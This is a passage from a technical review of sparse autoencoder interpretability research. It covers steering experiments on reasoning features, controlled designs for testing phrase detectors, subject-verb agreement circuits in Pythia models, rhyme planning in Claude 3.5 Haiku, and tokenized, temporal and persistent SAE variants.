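| 1053 | 20.0% | 13.6% |
| 0 | 10.0% | 20.2% |
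| 578 | 26.7% | 33.3% |

Steering with two of the three features reduced scores sharply, although the abstract describes the effects as "minimal changes". On AIME, feature 0 reduced the number of correct answers from eight to three. On GPQA, features 1053 and 0 each lowered the score below the roughly 25% expected from guessing among four options. The steered model may often have failed to give a usable answer.

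This doesn't contradict the improvements Galichin and colleagues found, because they used a different model, SAE and features. They also tried several strengths on ten features to find a range that didn't seriously damage the model. The same multiple could be too strong for a feature in Gemma, and a weaker setting might have improved scores or left them unchanged.

Better scores wouldn't have shown that a feature represents reasoning either. Suppose a feature only makes "wait" more likely. After writing "wait", the model may check its work because its training texts usually continue that way. The feature would then improve the answer without representing the check or the error. Ma and colleagues make this argument and note that simple changes to the wording and length of a model's output can raise scores on reasoning tests.

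One way to test this is to insert "wait" into the output about as often as steering produces it, and in similar places. If accuracy rises by the same amount, the word is probably enough to explain the improvement. If steering helps more, or still helps when the model can't write "wait" or similar words, the feature must do something beyond adding the word. Feature 61104 would be a good candidate for this test because it gave the largest gain on AIME without making the reasoning longer.

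### Separating planning phrases from inference

A better test would vary the wording and the inference independently. The invented texts below illustrate this for a feature that seems to detect "First, I need to". They all end just before the answer, "Thursday".

| | The model has to infer the day | The text states the day |
|---|---|---|
| **With a planning phrase** | The parcel leaves on Monday and takes three days. First, I need to find the arrival day. The parcel arrives on | The parcel leaves on Monday and gets here Thursday. First, I need to find the arrival day. The parcel arrives on |
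| **Without one** | The parcel leaves on Monday and takes three days. Yesterday, I forgot to ask the arrival day. The parcel arrives on | The parcel leaves on Monday and gets here Thursday. Yesterday, I forgot to ask the arrival day. The parcel arrives on |

Both middle sentences contain a comma, "I", "to" and "the", so if the feature is inactive without the planning phrase, the absence of one of these tokens can't be the reason. Keeping these tokens in both sentences avoids a weakness in many of the published paraphrases, which removed the token the feature fires on.

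Researchers should first check that the model makes the inference. Changing "Monday" to "Tuesday" should change its prediction to "Friday" in the left column but leave it at "Thursday" in the right column. If the left-column prediction doesn't change, the model isn't using the departure day, and the text can't serve as an example of inference.

They could then record the feature's highest activation after the first sentence. The first sentence has to be left out because its wording differs between the columns. For a feature with a maximum of 10, four explanations predict the following activations:

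| What the feature responds to | Phrase and inference | Phrase only | Inference only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The planning phrase | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Inference | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Either one, with the effects added | 10 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Only the two together | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All four explanations predict 10 in the first column of results and 0 in the last, so only the two middle columns can distinguish them. Comparing reasoning texts with general text can't do this, because it mostly uses the cases in the first and last columns.

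The counterexamples in the Gemini study were meant to fill those columns. A successful false positive should contain the phrase without inference and have an activation above 5, while a successful false negative should contain inference without the phrase and have an activation below 0.5. Only the first explanation, wording, predicts both results, so the study is strong evidence for it over the other three if the texts belong in these columns. The dispute about recipes and paraphrases is about whether they do.

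Real activations won't match any row exactly, so it helps to calculate three effects. Let $A$, $B$, $C$ and $D$ be the average activations in the four columns, from left to right:

$$\text{phrase effect} = \frac{A+B-C-D}{2}$$

$$\text{inference effect} = \frac{A+C-B-D}{2}$$

$$\text{interaction} = A-B-C+D$$

A feature for the phrase has an effect of 10 for the phrase, 0 for inference and 0 for their interaction, while a feature for inference has effects of 0, 10 and 0. If the feature responds to both, the phrase and inference each have an effect of 5. The interaction is then 0 if the two effects add, and 10 if the feature activates only when both are present. Averaging over many problems about things such as ages, prices and distances would keep the result from depending on parcels or days of the week.

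The design still can't separate planning from the wording of a plan, because "First, I need to" contains both. A third version of the middle sentence would help, such as "My opening task is finding the arrival day", which states the same plan without "First", "I" or "need to". A feature for planning should still activate on this version, but a feature for the original phrase should not.

Testing reflection features requires varying a different pair of conditions, whether the text contains an error and whether "Wait" comes next. For example, "17 + 25 = 32." (wrong) and "17 + 25 = 42." (correct) can each be followed by "Wait" or "Next". The feature's activation at the full stop can't depend on the next word. A feature that only detects "Wait" should be inactive at the full stop and active on "Wait" in both texts. A feature that detects errors should already be active at the full stop after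 32.

A feature that predicts "Wait" could behave like a feature that detects errors, because "Wait" is more likely after an error. Researchers could tell them apart using texts that mark corrections differently, such as a teacher's notes that put "Incorrect" after each wrong answer. A feature that detects errors should still respond at the full stop that ends a wrong answer, but one that predicts "Wait" should respond much less.

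The same texts could also show whether information about reasoning is spread across features. Researchers could train a linear probe on all the SAE's feature activations at the last token before the answer, then test on new kinds of problem whether it distinguishes texts where the answer must be inferred from texts that state it. If the probe succeeds with and without planning phrases, but no single feature's activation differs much between the two kinds of text, the SAE has kept the information but has no individual feature for it.

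## From recognising a grammatical pattern to using it in a computation

Even a carefully controlled test of what activates a feature can't show whether the model uses that feature. To show that it contributes to a choice such as "is" or "are", researchers have to change its activation and find that the choice changes too. They also need to find the later component that uses it, because removing almost any part of a model can make its output generally worse.

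### What a feature reads and what it writes

*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* compares a feature's encoder and decoder weights with the model's own token vectors, without running any text. For feature $i$ and token $v$, the two scores are

$$r_i(v) = w_i \cdot e_v \qquad\qquad s_i(v) = \mathrm{norm}(d_i) \cdot u_v$$

Here $w_i$ is the feature's encoder row and $d_i$ its decoder direction. The model uses the vector $e_v$ when it takes in token $v$, and the vector $u_v$ when it calculates how likely $v$ is to come next. It applies the rescaling function "norm" just before that calculation. A high $r_i(v)$ means the token tends to activate the feature, and a high $s_i(v)$ means the active feature makes the token more likely.

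A "need to" feature should have a high read score for "to" and high write scores for verbs such as "leave". Its read score for "need" could be low, because an attention head changes the direction of a word's vector when it copies the word to the next position. Someone who looked only at the read scores could therefore mistake it for a single-token feature for "to".

A feature can also influence attention in the next layer. Its direction can change which earlier positions the current one attends to, or how strongly later positions attend to the current one. A feature that marks the end of a clause could affect attention in this way without making any particular next word more likely.

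In Llama-3.1-8B, many features in the early layers had read scores that picked out a coherent group of tokens, but almost none had write scores that did. By the last layer, over half the features had write scores that picked out such a group. Features in this model seem to shift from recognising words to predicting them. The two Gemma-2 models showed no such shift, probably because they use the same vectors for incoming and predicted tokens.

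The paper then tested these predictions by ablation. In each sampled layer, it took 100 features with a coherent group of output tokens and ablated each one on the text that activated it most. This changed the score of the feature's top token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer. Ablating a comparison feature, which was active at the same position and had a decoder direction of similar length, changed the score by a median of 0.02 to 0.13. Features that the weights linked to attention also had much larger effects on attention than their comparison features. The median ratio between the two effects was at least 43 for features that changed what a position attended to, and at least 9 for features that changed how much attention it received.

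These are good controls, and they show that decoder weights can predict a feature's immediate effect, but not that the effect matters for a behaviour such as agreement. The definition of a coherent group also favours groups made up of different spellings of one word, such as "http" and "HTTP". A "need to" feature that promotes "leave", "pay" and "find" would probably not meet it, despite its clear grammatical effect.

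### Accurate detectors with weak effects

How well a real grammatical feature detects its pattern can be a very poor guide to how much it affects the model's output. In *LinguaLens*, Jing, Yao and colleagues (2025) studied 145 linguistic phenomena in Llama-3.1-8B, 99 in English and 46 in Chinese. They wrote 50 sentences containing each phenomenon, then removed it from each sentence with the smallest possible edit. For example, changing "is eaten" to "eats" removes the passive.

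They counted an SAE feature as on if its activation reached a threshold, and calculated two probabilities:

$$S = P(\text{on with the phenomenon} \mid \text{off without it})$$

$$N = P(\text{off without the phenomenon} \mid \text{on with it})$$

$S$ is the probability of sufficiency and $N$ is the probability of necessity. Their harmonic mean, $2SN/(S+N)$, is high only if both are high. Both probabilities concern what activates the feature, so despite their names, neither measures the feature's effect on the model.

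The researchers measured a feature's effect by setting its activation to 0 or to 10 while the model wrote. GPT-4o then judged whether the phenomenon had become less or more prominent than in the model's normal output. They ran 50 trials of each kind and repeated them with randomly chosen features from the same layer. An earlier version of the study, *Sparse Auto-Encoder Interprets Linguistic Features in Large Language Models* (Jing, Yao and colleagues, 2025), gives detection scores for four of the features used in these interventions. The table shows both sets of results, with the result for random features in brackets.

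| Feature | Detection score | More prominent at activation 10 | Less prominent at activation 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past tense | 100% | 12% (4%) | 48% (44%) |
| Linking verb | 92.4% | 52% (24%) | 48% (40%) |
| Simile | 92.2% | 72% (52%) | 48% (52%) |
| Politeness | 98.1% | 60% (32%) | 44% (20%) |

The past-tense feature made no errors on the test sentences, but removing it reduced the past tense in only two more of the 50 trials than removing random features did. Of the four features, only the politeness feature had an ablation effect clearly larger than chance could explain.

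Jing and colleagues suggest that other features compensate when one is missing. They removed up to four related features at once for simile and politeness, but this increased the effect only slightly relative to removing random features. All four were in one layer, so features in other layers could still have compensated. Alternatively, the past-tense feature may respond to the tense of verbs already in the text, while the tense of the next verb depends on something else in the model. Measuring the probabilities of "walked" and "walks" after "Yesterday she" would be a more sensitive test than asking GPT-4o to judge a whole passage.

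The results at activation 10 look stronger, but that setting is almost 30 times a typical maximum. In layer 8, where the past-tense feature is, the features selected for English word forms had an average maximum activation of 0.35. Steering at 10 can show that a direction is able to push the output towards the past tense, but not that the model relies on it at ordinary strength. The same problem affects steering with supposed reasoning features.

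Even the detection scores could have a simpler explanation, because an edit that removes a phenomenon also removes some of the words that express it. One of the study's examples contrasts "Would you please sit down" with "Please sit down". A feature that responds to the words "Would you" would separate these perfectly without representing politeness. A feature that seems to represent past tense might likewise respond only to "-ed". If it does represent past tense, it should also be active on "went" and inactive on the adjective in "the locked door".

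### Grammatical features shared across languages

A feature that depends on English wording shouldn't respond to the same grammatical property in Turkish. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025), Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues looked for features that respond to the same property in different languages. They studied two models, Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B, using sentences in 23 languages whose grammar linguists had annotated. Llama 3's training text was mostly English, while Aya's developers built it for these 23 languages.

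For each language, researchers trained classifiers to identify grammatical properties, such as number, gender or tense, from the model's middle-layer vectors, with one classifier per property. They then estimated how much each SAE feature influenced each classifier's answer and kept the 32 most influential. Up to half of these features were the same across languages. One feature was among the most influential for gender in all 15 languages that mark gender.

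The researchers then reran the classifiers with some features removed. In Llama 3, removing every feature that was influential in at least two languages lowered average accuracy to 61%, which they describe as near chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of those features lowered it to 64%. The classifiers therefore relied mostly on a small set of widely shared features.

The drop in accuracy is unsurprising, since the researchers had chosen features for their influence on these same classifiers. The large effect of the shared features is more informative, because no English n-gram could explain it and a list of words would have to cover many languages. This is strong evidence that some SAE features represent a grammatical property across very different wordings.

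A feature's effect on a classifier is weaker evidence that the model uses the feature than its effect on what the model writes. Brinkmann and colleagues noticed that some features with a large effect on a classifier had much less effect on the model's output. They tested the effect on output by changing one feature for number, gender or tense while the model translated between English, French, German and Turkish. This was often enough to change that property in the translation, and it rarely changed the others. For some properties, changing one feature was often not enough, and they had to adjust the strength of the change for each property and language. As in LinguaLens, they often had to set activations well above their natural range.

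The classifiers also had an easier task than the model does when it chooses a verb. They received the sum of the vectors at all positions in a sentence, so they could detect a plural noun without identifying its role. To choose "are" in "The keys that the man holds are", the model has to use the number of "keys" rather than "man".

### Working through an agreement sentence

The model predicts "are" at "holds", the last word it has processed. The noun closest to "are" is "man", which is singular, as is "holds". The invented examples below compare the correct verb with the predictions of three simple rules.

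| Text so far | Correct verb | Copy the number of the last two words | Plural if any noun is plural | Copy the number of the first noun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The keys that the man holds | are | is | are | are |
| The key that the man holds | is | is | is | is |
| The keys that the men hold | are | are | are | are |
| The key that the men hold | is | are | are | is |
| By the doors, the key that the man holds | is | is | are | are |

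A bigram detector fails on the first two rows because both end in "man holds", so its activation is the same in both, but the correct verb differs. A detector for the last four words, "that the man holds", would also fail. Counting back from the end, the rows first differ at the fifth word, so a detector would need to cover at least the last five words to distinguish them.

The second rule first fails on the fourth row. The last rule is harder to exclude, because it gets the first four rows right and fails only when another noun comes before the subject. An agreement test in which every sentence begins with its subject can't distinguish this rule from real agreement.

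To choose the correct verb in all five, the model needs to detect that "keys" is plural, carry this information past the clause to "holds", and use it to make "are" more likely than "is". Each step can involve features with simple triggers. For example, a feature that detects plural nouns doesn't have to respond to relative clauses, provided that something else selects the right noun later.

### Tracing the features behind the verb

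Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, traced this process in Pythia-70M, a small model with six layers. They trained SAEs on the residual stream and on the outputs of every attention layer and MLP. Their sentences came in pairs that differed only in the number of the subject, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". For each pair, they measured the model's preference

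$$m = \log P(\text{are}) - \log P(\text{is})$$

The effect of a feature is the change in $m$ when its activation in one sentence is replaced with its activation in the other. Testing every feature separately would require a huge number of runs, so the researchers estimated the effect as

$$\text{effect} \approx \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\,\big(a_{\text{other}} - a_{\text{original}}\big)$$

where $a$ is the feature's activation. Suppose a feature has an activation of 4 at "keys" and 0 at "key", and that raising it slightly increases $m$ by 0.3 per unit. Replacing 4 with 0 should then lower $m$ by about 1.2. The estimate assumes that $m$ changes at a constant rate, which was a poor assumption in the early layers. To correct for this, Marks and colleagues averaged the rate over ten points between the two activations.

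For sentences like "The athlete that the managers like", where the model must choose between "does" and "do", they found two routes from the subject to the verb. Both begin with features that detect whether the subject is singular or plural. In the first, these features promote matching verb forms in general. In the second, features that detect the boundary of a relative clause or prepositional phrase help move this information to its end, where other features favour singular or plural verbs. In a sentence where "keys" is followed by a relative clause that starts with "that" and ends with "holds", the boundary features would probably respond to "that", and the verb features would be active at "holds".

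The boundary features are the most relevant to phrases. In this circuit, a feature that fires on "that" after a noun would help the model connect a verb to a subject several words earlier, though it might look like a bigram detector from its examples alone. Marks and colleagues also found that people who labelled features often named a topic, such as politics, and overlooked grammatical patterns such as plural nouns.

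The circuit for relative clauses overlapped substantially with the one for prepositional phrases, as in "The secretaries near the cars". This suggests that the boundary features aren't specific to one construction. The relative-clause circuit overlapped less with the circuit for a verb inside the clause, such as "like" in "The athlete that the managers like", where the verb's subject is the second noun.

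How much of the behaviour the circuit explains is less impressive. The researchers replaced everything outside the circuit with its average value and measured how much of the model's preference remained:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m(C)$ is the preference with only the circuit intact, $m(M)$ is the full model's preference, and $m(\varnothing)$ is the preference with everything averaged. The hand-labelled relative-clause circuit had 86 nodes and a faithfulness of 0.21. It was kept small so that every node could be inspected. Some nodes represent the part of the vector that the SAE failed to reconstruct, so they have no interpretation. The account of the two routes is plausible and rests on causal estimates, but it describes only about a fifth of the model's preference.

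*RelP* (2025) later found agreement circuits using a different method of estimating effects. It used the same model and SAEs, so it is more a check on the search method than an independent replication.

### Agreement in a larger model

The strongest evidence for the individual steps comes from neurons, not SAE features. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, studied Pythia-1b, which has 16 layers. They reduced one route for agreement to 18 MLP neurons and a single attention head:

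| Part of the route | Position in the example | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Ten neurons in layers 1 to 12 | "keys" | Have high activations on plural subjects |
| One head in layer 13 | "holds" | Brings the subject's number to this position |
| Eight neurons in layers 14 and 15 | "holds" | Raise or lower the probability of the matching verb |

The first ten neurons were about as active on singular subjects as on words that aren't nouns, so the researchers think of them as plural detectors. Some of the last eight make the correct verb less likely, so a neuron can take part in a computation without helping it.

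Yao and colleagues measured the circuit's effect in two ways. Let $G$ be the log of the ratio between the probabilities of the correct and incorrect verb. If $G_{\text{avg}}$ is its value when the circuit has its average activations, and $G_{\text{swap}}$ its value when the circuit has the activations from the sentence with the other subject, then

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{G - G_{\text{avg}}}{G} \qquad\qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{G - G_{\text{swap}}}{G - G_{\text{other}}}$$

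$G_{\text{other}}$ is the value when the model reads the other sentence normally but is still scored against the first sentence's correct verb. These terms describe effects on the output, whereas LinguaLens uses the same names for probabilities.

For relative clauses like the one in the example, $G$ was 4.30, necessity was 76% and sufficiency was 80%. If the logarithms are natural, the correct verb was typically about 74 times as likely as the wrong one. Averaging the circuit's activations lowered $G$ to 1.03, a ratio of about 3. Swapping them lowered it to −2.58, making the wrong verb about 13 times as likely. Changing 18 neurons and one head is therefore usually enough to make the model write the verb for the other subject, without changing the text.

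The researchers found the circuit using prepositional phrases, so its success on relative clauses is evidence that it generalises. It also worked on 80 sentences from Wikipedia, with a necessity of 73% and a sufficiency of 82%. These natural sentences are useful because the templates are simple and put the subject first. A larger set with other nouns before the subject, as in the last row of the earlier table, would do more to exclude the first-noun rule.

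The information passing through the head was also very simple. One direction in the head's 256-dimensional output accounted for essentially all of its effect on agreement, and changing the other 255 had little effect. The later neurons can therefore work from one number that indicates singular or plural, without the word "keys" or a detailed representation of it.

To test which later component uses a neuron's output, Yao and colleagues changed the neuron twice. The first time, they let the change affect everything after it. The second time, they held what one attention head received from the neuron's position at its original value. Any part of the effect that disappeared must have passed through that head. This gives more information than ordinary ablation, which can show that a component matters without showing how.

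The 2026 circuit supports the general sequence that Marks and colleagues describe, from subject number to verb form. It doesn't directly test their clause-boundary features, because the final circuit includes no neurons on the words between the subject and the verb. Yao and colleagues found that neurons at the preposition and another head in layer 15 also carried information about agreement, so the circuit is only one of the routes this information takes through the model.

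It also failed when the researchers added an adverb to the template, as in the invented example "The keys to the cabinet certainly". If the model still chose the correct verb in such sentences, it must have used other components. A feature or neuron that is essential in one construction can therefore be irrelevant in a very similar one.

The components a model uses for a single construction can change during training. Pythia-1b reached 99% accuracy on the agreement test after 2,000 training steps and ended at 95% after 143,000. Two heads in layer 15 carried most of the information at first, but by step 18,000 the head in layer 13 was the most important. In ten training runs of a smaller model, the three most important heads were never the same at both stages. Researchers can't assume that a component has the same role in another version of a model, even if the behaviour looks unchanged.

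SAEs may not be necessary for finding circuits that carry out grammatical computations. In Pythia-70M, Marks and colleagues needed about 1,500 neurons to explain half of the model's preference, while fewer than 100 SAE nodes explained most of it on average. But they counted any single dimension of a vector inside the model as a neuron, including dimensions of the residual stream. Yao and colleagues used only MLP activations after the nonlinearity, and they report that Arora and colleagues (2026) found circuits of such activations as sparse as those made from SAE features. A good SAE feature can still be easier to interpret.

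### Holding and revising a parse

For subject-verb agreement, the model has to keep a fact about the subject until the verb. In a garden-path sentence, it also has to deal with a reading that turns out to be wrong. For example, in "While the tenants cooked the soup", "the soup" seems to be the object of "cooked". If the next word is "boiled", "the soup" must instead be the subject of a new clause.

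The text up to "soup" is the same under both readings, so until the next word, the model can only favour one reading or represent both with different strengths.

Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, used SAEs to find the features that determine which continuation a model prefers in sentences with two possible readings. Many of the important features related to syntactic structure, but others reflected heuristics unrelated to syntax. Most of the active features favoured one reading, while some simultaneously favoured the other. This suggests that the model gives weight to both readings rather than just one.

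A phrase feature could contribute to this choice without representing a complete parse. A feature for "cooked the" might make the object reading more likely because "cooked" usually takes an object. A comparison with "While the tenants slept the soup" would help test this, because "slept" normally can't take one. If ablating the feature after "cooked the" shifts probability from a comma towards "boiled", the feature affects the choice between readings. If every next word changes by a similar amount, the effect probably has little to do with the parse.

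Hanna and Mueller also asked the model follow-up questions about the sentences, such as who did what. In answering, the model didn't reuse the features that had influenced how it continued the sentences. Whether a feature is "used for parsing" therefore depends on the task, since it can affect the next word without contributing to a later answer about the same sentence.

### Planning a word before writing the line

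The features in these grammatical cases represent something about the text so far, but a model can also represent a particular word that it will write several positions later. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet. It uses attribution graphs, which map how features influence each other and the output on one prompt. The features come from a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that learns to predict an MLP's output.

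The first line of the couplet ended in "grab it", and the model's second line ended in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature there, the model ended the line with "habit". When they added a feature for "green" instead, it ended the line with "green".

A list of top tokens would show the feature firing on a line break, but its trigger is the earlier sound of "grab it", and its main effect comes several words later. This differs from a feature on "I" that makes "need" the likely next word. "Rabbit" would be a poor first word for the line, so the model has to write other words that lead to it.

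The feature can represent the model's candidate for a later position, such as "rabbit", but it can't detect a word that hasn't appeared. If changing the feature changes the end of the line, that is much better evidence of planning than a planning phrase in the text. A phrase such as "First, I need to" might occur without any such feature, and the line break in the couplet contains no planning words.

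### When a phrase detector is a step in a computation

A feature that detects specific wording can also take part in a grammatical computation, because the computation takes words as its input. The boundary features in the agreement circuit might respond simply to "that" after a noun and still help carry the subject's number to the verb. By contrast, the past-tense feature in LinguaLens has a perfect detection score, but removing it has no clear effect. We therefore can't infer a feature's role in a computation from how abstract its trigger is.

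Simple triggers can also develop into broader ones over several layers. In the earlier version of LinguaLens, Jing and colleagues followed a metaphor feature through two example sentences. In layers 5 to 14, it was active on the word after "like" in one sentence and on parts of "as… as" in the other. Around layer 19, it was active on the cue word and the whole phrase that named the comparison. This fits a process that begins with fixed wording, but they applied the SAE from layer 26 to every other layer, so some of the changes may come from using it on vectors it wasn't trained to reconstruct.

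A phrase detector counts as a step in a deeper computation if it affects a later choice that depends on the grammar, and that effect passes through a component that takes the detector's output as input. For a "need to" feature, the effect on the next word is easiest to measure, but an increase in the probability of verbs right after "to" could be a simple association between the phrase and its usual continuation. "The tenants need to pack and" is a better test. The next verb should be "leave" rather than "left" because "need to" still governs it after two intervening words.

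Suppose that removing the feature at "to" lowers the log of the ratio between the probabilities of "leave" and "left" after "and" by 2.0. If the drop is only 0.5 when one attention head still receives its original input from "to", then 75% of the effect passes through that head. Removing comparison features of the same strength at "to" should have little effect on this ratio. These results would show that the model carries information forward from the phrase and uses it to predict the verb form, even if the feature fires only on "need to".

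The model could have separate detectors for "need to", "hopes to" and "unable to" and still compute the single fact that the next verb must be an infinitive, if the detectors' directions share a component that later layers use for this. Pythia-1b does something similar with agreement, where ten plural detectors contribute to a single direction in one head. In that case, labelling the detectors one at a time would produce a list of phrases and miss the variable they share.

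Researchers could look for this variable by exchanging the features' contributions. In "The tenants need to pack and", they could replace what the "need to" feature adds at "to" with what the "hopes to" feature normally adds. If the model uses only the shared component, "leave" should remain more probable than "left". Substituting the contribution of a "went to" feature should make "left" more probable relative to "leave". If "leave" does not remain more probable with the "hopes to" contribution, the later layers are probably using something specific to "need to".

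## Autoencoders designed to separate single words from longer context

Because short n-grams are so common, much of a standard SAE's dictionary represents the current word alone. This makes it harder to find what "need to" and "hopes to" have in common, so several groups have changed the SAE's design. One design stores a vector for each token in a separate table, while others connect the SAE's activations at different positions.

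### A lookup table for the current token

In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm keep the standard encoder and add one term to the reconstruction:

$$\hat a_t = W_{dec} f(a_t) + b_{dec} + W_{lookup}(x_t)$$

Here $a_t$ is the model's vector at position $t$, and $W_{lookup}(x_t)$ is a learned vector for the token there. The learned vector for "to" is the same in "need to" and "went to", so the features only have to reconstruct what differs between them. Each learned vector starts as a scaled copy of the vector the model produces for that token right after the start-of-text marker.

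The encoder doesn't use the table, so a feature could still fire on every "to". But there is little to gain from learning one, because it would mostly repeat information the table already supplies. A "need to" feature is still useful because the table's entry for "to" doesn't reflect the preceding "need". Its direction might also be clearer than in a standard SAE, where absorption could add the "to" direction to it. With the table, the feature only has to represent what "need" contributes.

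In layer 8 of GPT-2 small, SAEs with a table reconstructed vectors as well as those without one while using about 25% fewer active features. Dooms and Wilhelm also tested the method on Pythia-1.4B, measuring how much the model's prediction loss rose when the SAE's output replaced the original vectors. The table reduced this increase from 7.6% to 4.5% at layer 12 and from 15.5% to 12.1% at layer 20. The proportional gain could be smaller at layer 20 because vectors in later layers depend less on the current token, but these SAEs were trained only briefly.

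Fewer than 5% of the features in the GPT-2 SAEs with a table responded to any single token on its own. In the public RES-JB dictionary, 76% did, but that dictionary was trained differently, and its test may have used a lower activation threshold. A closer comparison used two Top-K SAEs trained identically except for the table. The one with the table had far fewer features whose encoder weights resembled a single token's vector. In the minimum-suffix test, it also had fewer features that needed only one token, and generally more at each length above two tokens.

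The blind ratings of 20 features per SAE also changed. Both scales run from 1 to 5.

| SAE | Complexity without table | Complexity with table | Consistency without table | Consistency with table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.1 | 2.9 | 3.6 | 3.4 |
| Top-K | 1.7 | 3.0 | 3.4 | 4.2 |

On average, complexity rose from about the level of single words to that of phrases. The labels for the Top-K SAE with a table fit this increase. Dooms and Wilhelm sorted 26 features into categories, of which 13 were in groups for n-grams, bigrams or skipgrams, and only one had an overall theme (movie storylines).

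The samples are small, and a mistake kept one version of the standard SAE from learning its table. If the ratings came from that version, the increase to 2.9 can't show the effect of a trained table. The Top-K SAE results don't have this second problem, and they suggest that phrase features become more prominent when single tokens no longer need their own features.

Dooms and Wilhelm suggest extending the table to n-grams. This could help someone looking for broad topics, but giving "need to" its own entry would probably make features for it rarer, as happened with features for "to". GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 2.5 billion pairs of tokens, so a table could include only the most common pairs.

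### Encouraging similarity between neighbouring tokens

Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, begin with the assumption that meaning changes slowly over a text while syntax depends on nearby words. They assign 20% of the features to a high-level group and the rest to a low-level group, and train them with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert a_t - \hat a^{H}_t \rVert_2^2 + \lVert a_t - \hat a_t \rVert_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{contr}$$

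The reconstruction $\hat a^H_t$ uses only the high-level features, while $\hat a_t$ uses all of them. The low-level features can therefore fill in what the high-level ones miss. The last term applies only to the high-level group. Let $z^i_t$ be its activations at one token in example $i$, $z^i_{t-1}$ its activations at the token before, and $s$ their cosine similarity. For a batch of $N$ such pairs, the first half of the term is

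$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{s(z^i_t,\,z^i_{t-1})}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{s(z^i_t,\,z^j_{t-1})}}$$

The second half makes the same comparison starting from the earlier token. Suppose there are four pairs, and a token has a similarity of 0.9 to its own neighbour and 0.1 to the other three. Its contribution is 0.85, compared with 1.39 if all four similarities were equal. Including other examples in the comparison prevents an easy solution in which the high-level features are the same everywhere.

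A "need to" feature would increase this loss because it is active at "to" but not at "need". If four high-level features have an activation of 1 at both tokens, the similarity is 1. Adding a "need to" feature with an activation of 2 at "to" alone lowers the similarity to 0.71. The low-level group does not have this penalty, so phrase features should mostly move there instead of disappearing.

It is less clear that syntax as a whole moves into the low-level features. Bhalla and colleagues trained probes on the SAE activations to predict a question's topic, which question a token came from, and the token's part of speech. Their SAEs did better than existing designs on topic and question, and about as well on part of speech. Plots of the low-level features showed clusters for parts of speech, but separate probes showed that syntactic information was spread equally between the low-level and high-level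 features. They attribute this to the first term of the loss, which trains the high-level features to reconstruct the whole vector on their own. The high-level features can't do this well without information about the current word.

Part of speech is also a weak test of phrase features, since the current token is often enough to predict it. The word "to" is an exception, because the labeling software normally distinguishes the infinitive marker from the preposition. The probes' accuracy on "to" alone would therefore be a better test of sensitivity to earlier words.

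The division into two groups may also depend on details of training. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* retrained this design and measured how sharply features changed between neighbouring tokens, with lower scores meaning smoother features. In Gemma-2-2B, the high-level group was smoother than the other group, scoring 0.10 compared with 0.15. In Pythia-160M, the high-level group was less smooth, scoring 0.18 compared with 0.11, although Bhalla and colleagues had reported 0.09 compared with 0.17 for the same model.

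To motivate this design, Bhalla and colleagues list 58 features in a public SAE whose descriptions mention the word "the", as examples of superficial features. Some of these may respond to phrases, like the context-dependent "the" features that Bricken and colleagues found, and have incomplete descriptions.

### Learning how long each feature lasts

A fixed split requires researchers to decide in advance how many features should change slowly. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* describes a way to learn this separately for each feature. Its researchers first tested whether past activations help an ordinary SAE reconstruct later vectors. They added the activations from $\tau$ tokens earlier, with one weight per feature:

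$$\hat a'_t = \hat a_t + W_{dec}\big(w_\tau \odot f_{t-\tau}\big)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means that each activation is multiplied by its own weight. A positive weight means that after a feature fires, the later vector tends to contain more of that feature's direction than the SAE reconstructed. With a lag of one token, 76–91% of features had positive weights, depending on the model and type of SAE. This result is about reconstructing the next position's vector, so it doesn't show that past activations help predict the next word.

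The effect was also small. The average weight was 0.07–0.09, so an activation of 10 would typically add less than 1 at the next token, and the correction removed only 0.4–0.9% of the reconstruction error. About half the weights might be positive by chance even if past activations were useless. But when the researchers took the past activations from unrelated text, the average weight was within 0.001 of zero and the error didn't fall, which is good evidence that the small improvement depends on the real context.

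That control removes both the neighbouring words and the topic, so it can't show which of them matters. A second comparison helps separate them by keeping each sentence intact but joining sentences from different documents. The researchers measured how far the model's vector stayed aligned with a feature's direction after the feature fired. Their fitted curves imply that about 41% of the alignment at one token remained after 16 tokens in natural documents, compared with 8–9% in the shuffled ones. The alignment therefore seems to persist over this distance mainly because the document continues, and much less because of the phrase or sentence that activated the feature.

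The Persistent SAE adds a memory to each feature:

$$h_j^{(t)} = \lambda_j\, h_j^{(t-1)} + (1-\lambda_j)\, a_j^{(t)}$$

In this formula, $a_j^{(t)}$ is feature $j$'s activation at the current token, and $h_j^{(t)}$ is its state, which the decoder uses for the reconstruction. The learned coefficient $\lambda_j$ determines how much of the previous state remains. The table shows the state of an invented feature. The state starts at zero, and the feature's activation is 10 whenever it fires.

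| $\lambda_j$ | State when it fires once | One token later | Ten tokens later | State after firing on ten tokens in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 8.7 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 10.0 |
| 0.5 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 10.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 6.5 |

A coefficient of 0.9 suits a topic that lasts for many tokens but not a phrase that ends at "to". Larger decoder weights could make up for the low initial state, but the feature would then keep adding the phrase's direction to later words. Training should therefore give phrase features low coefficients.

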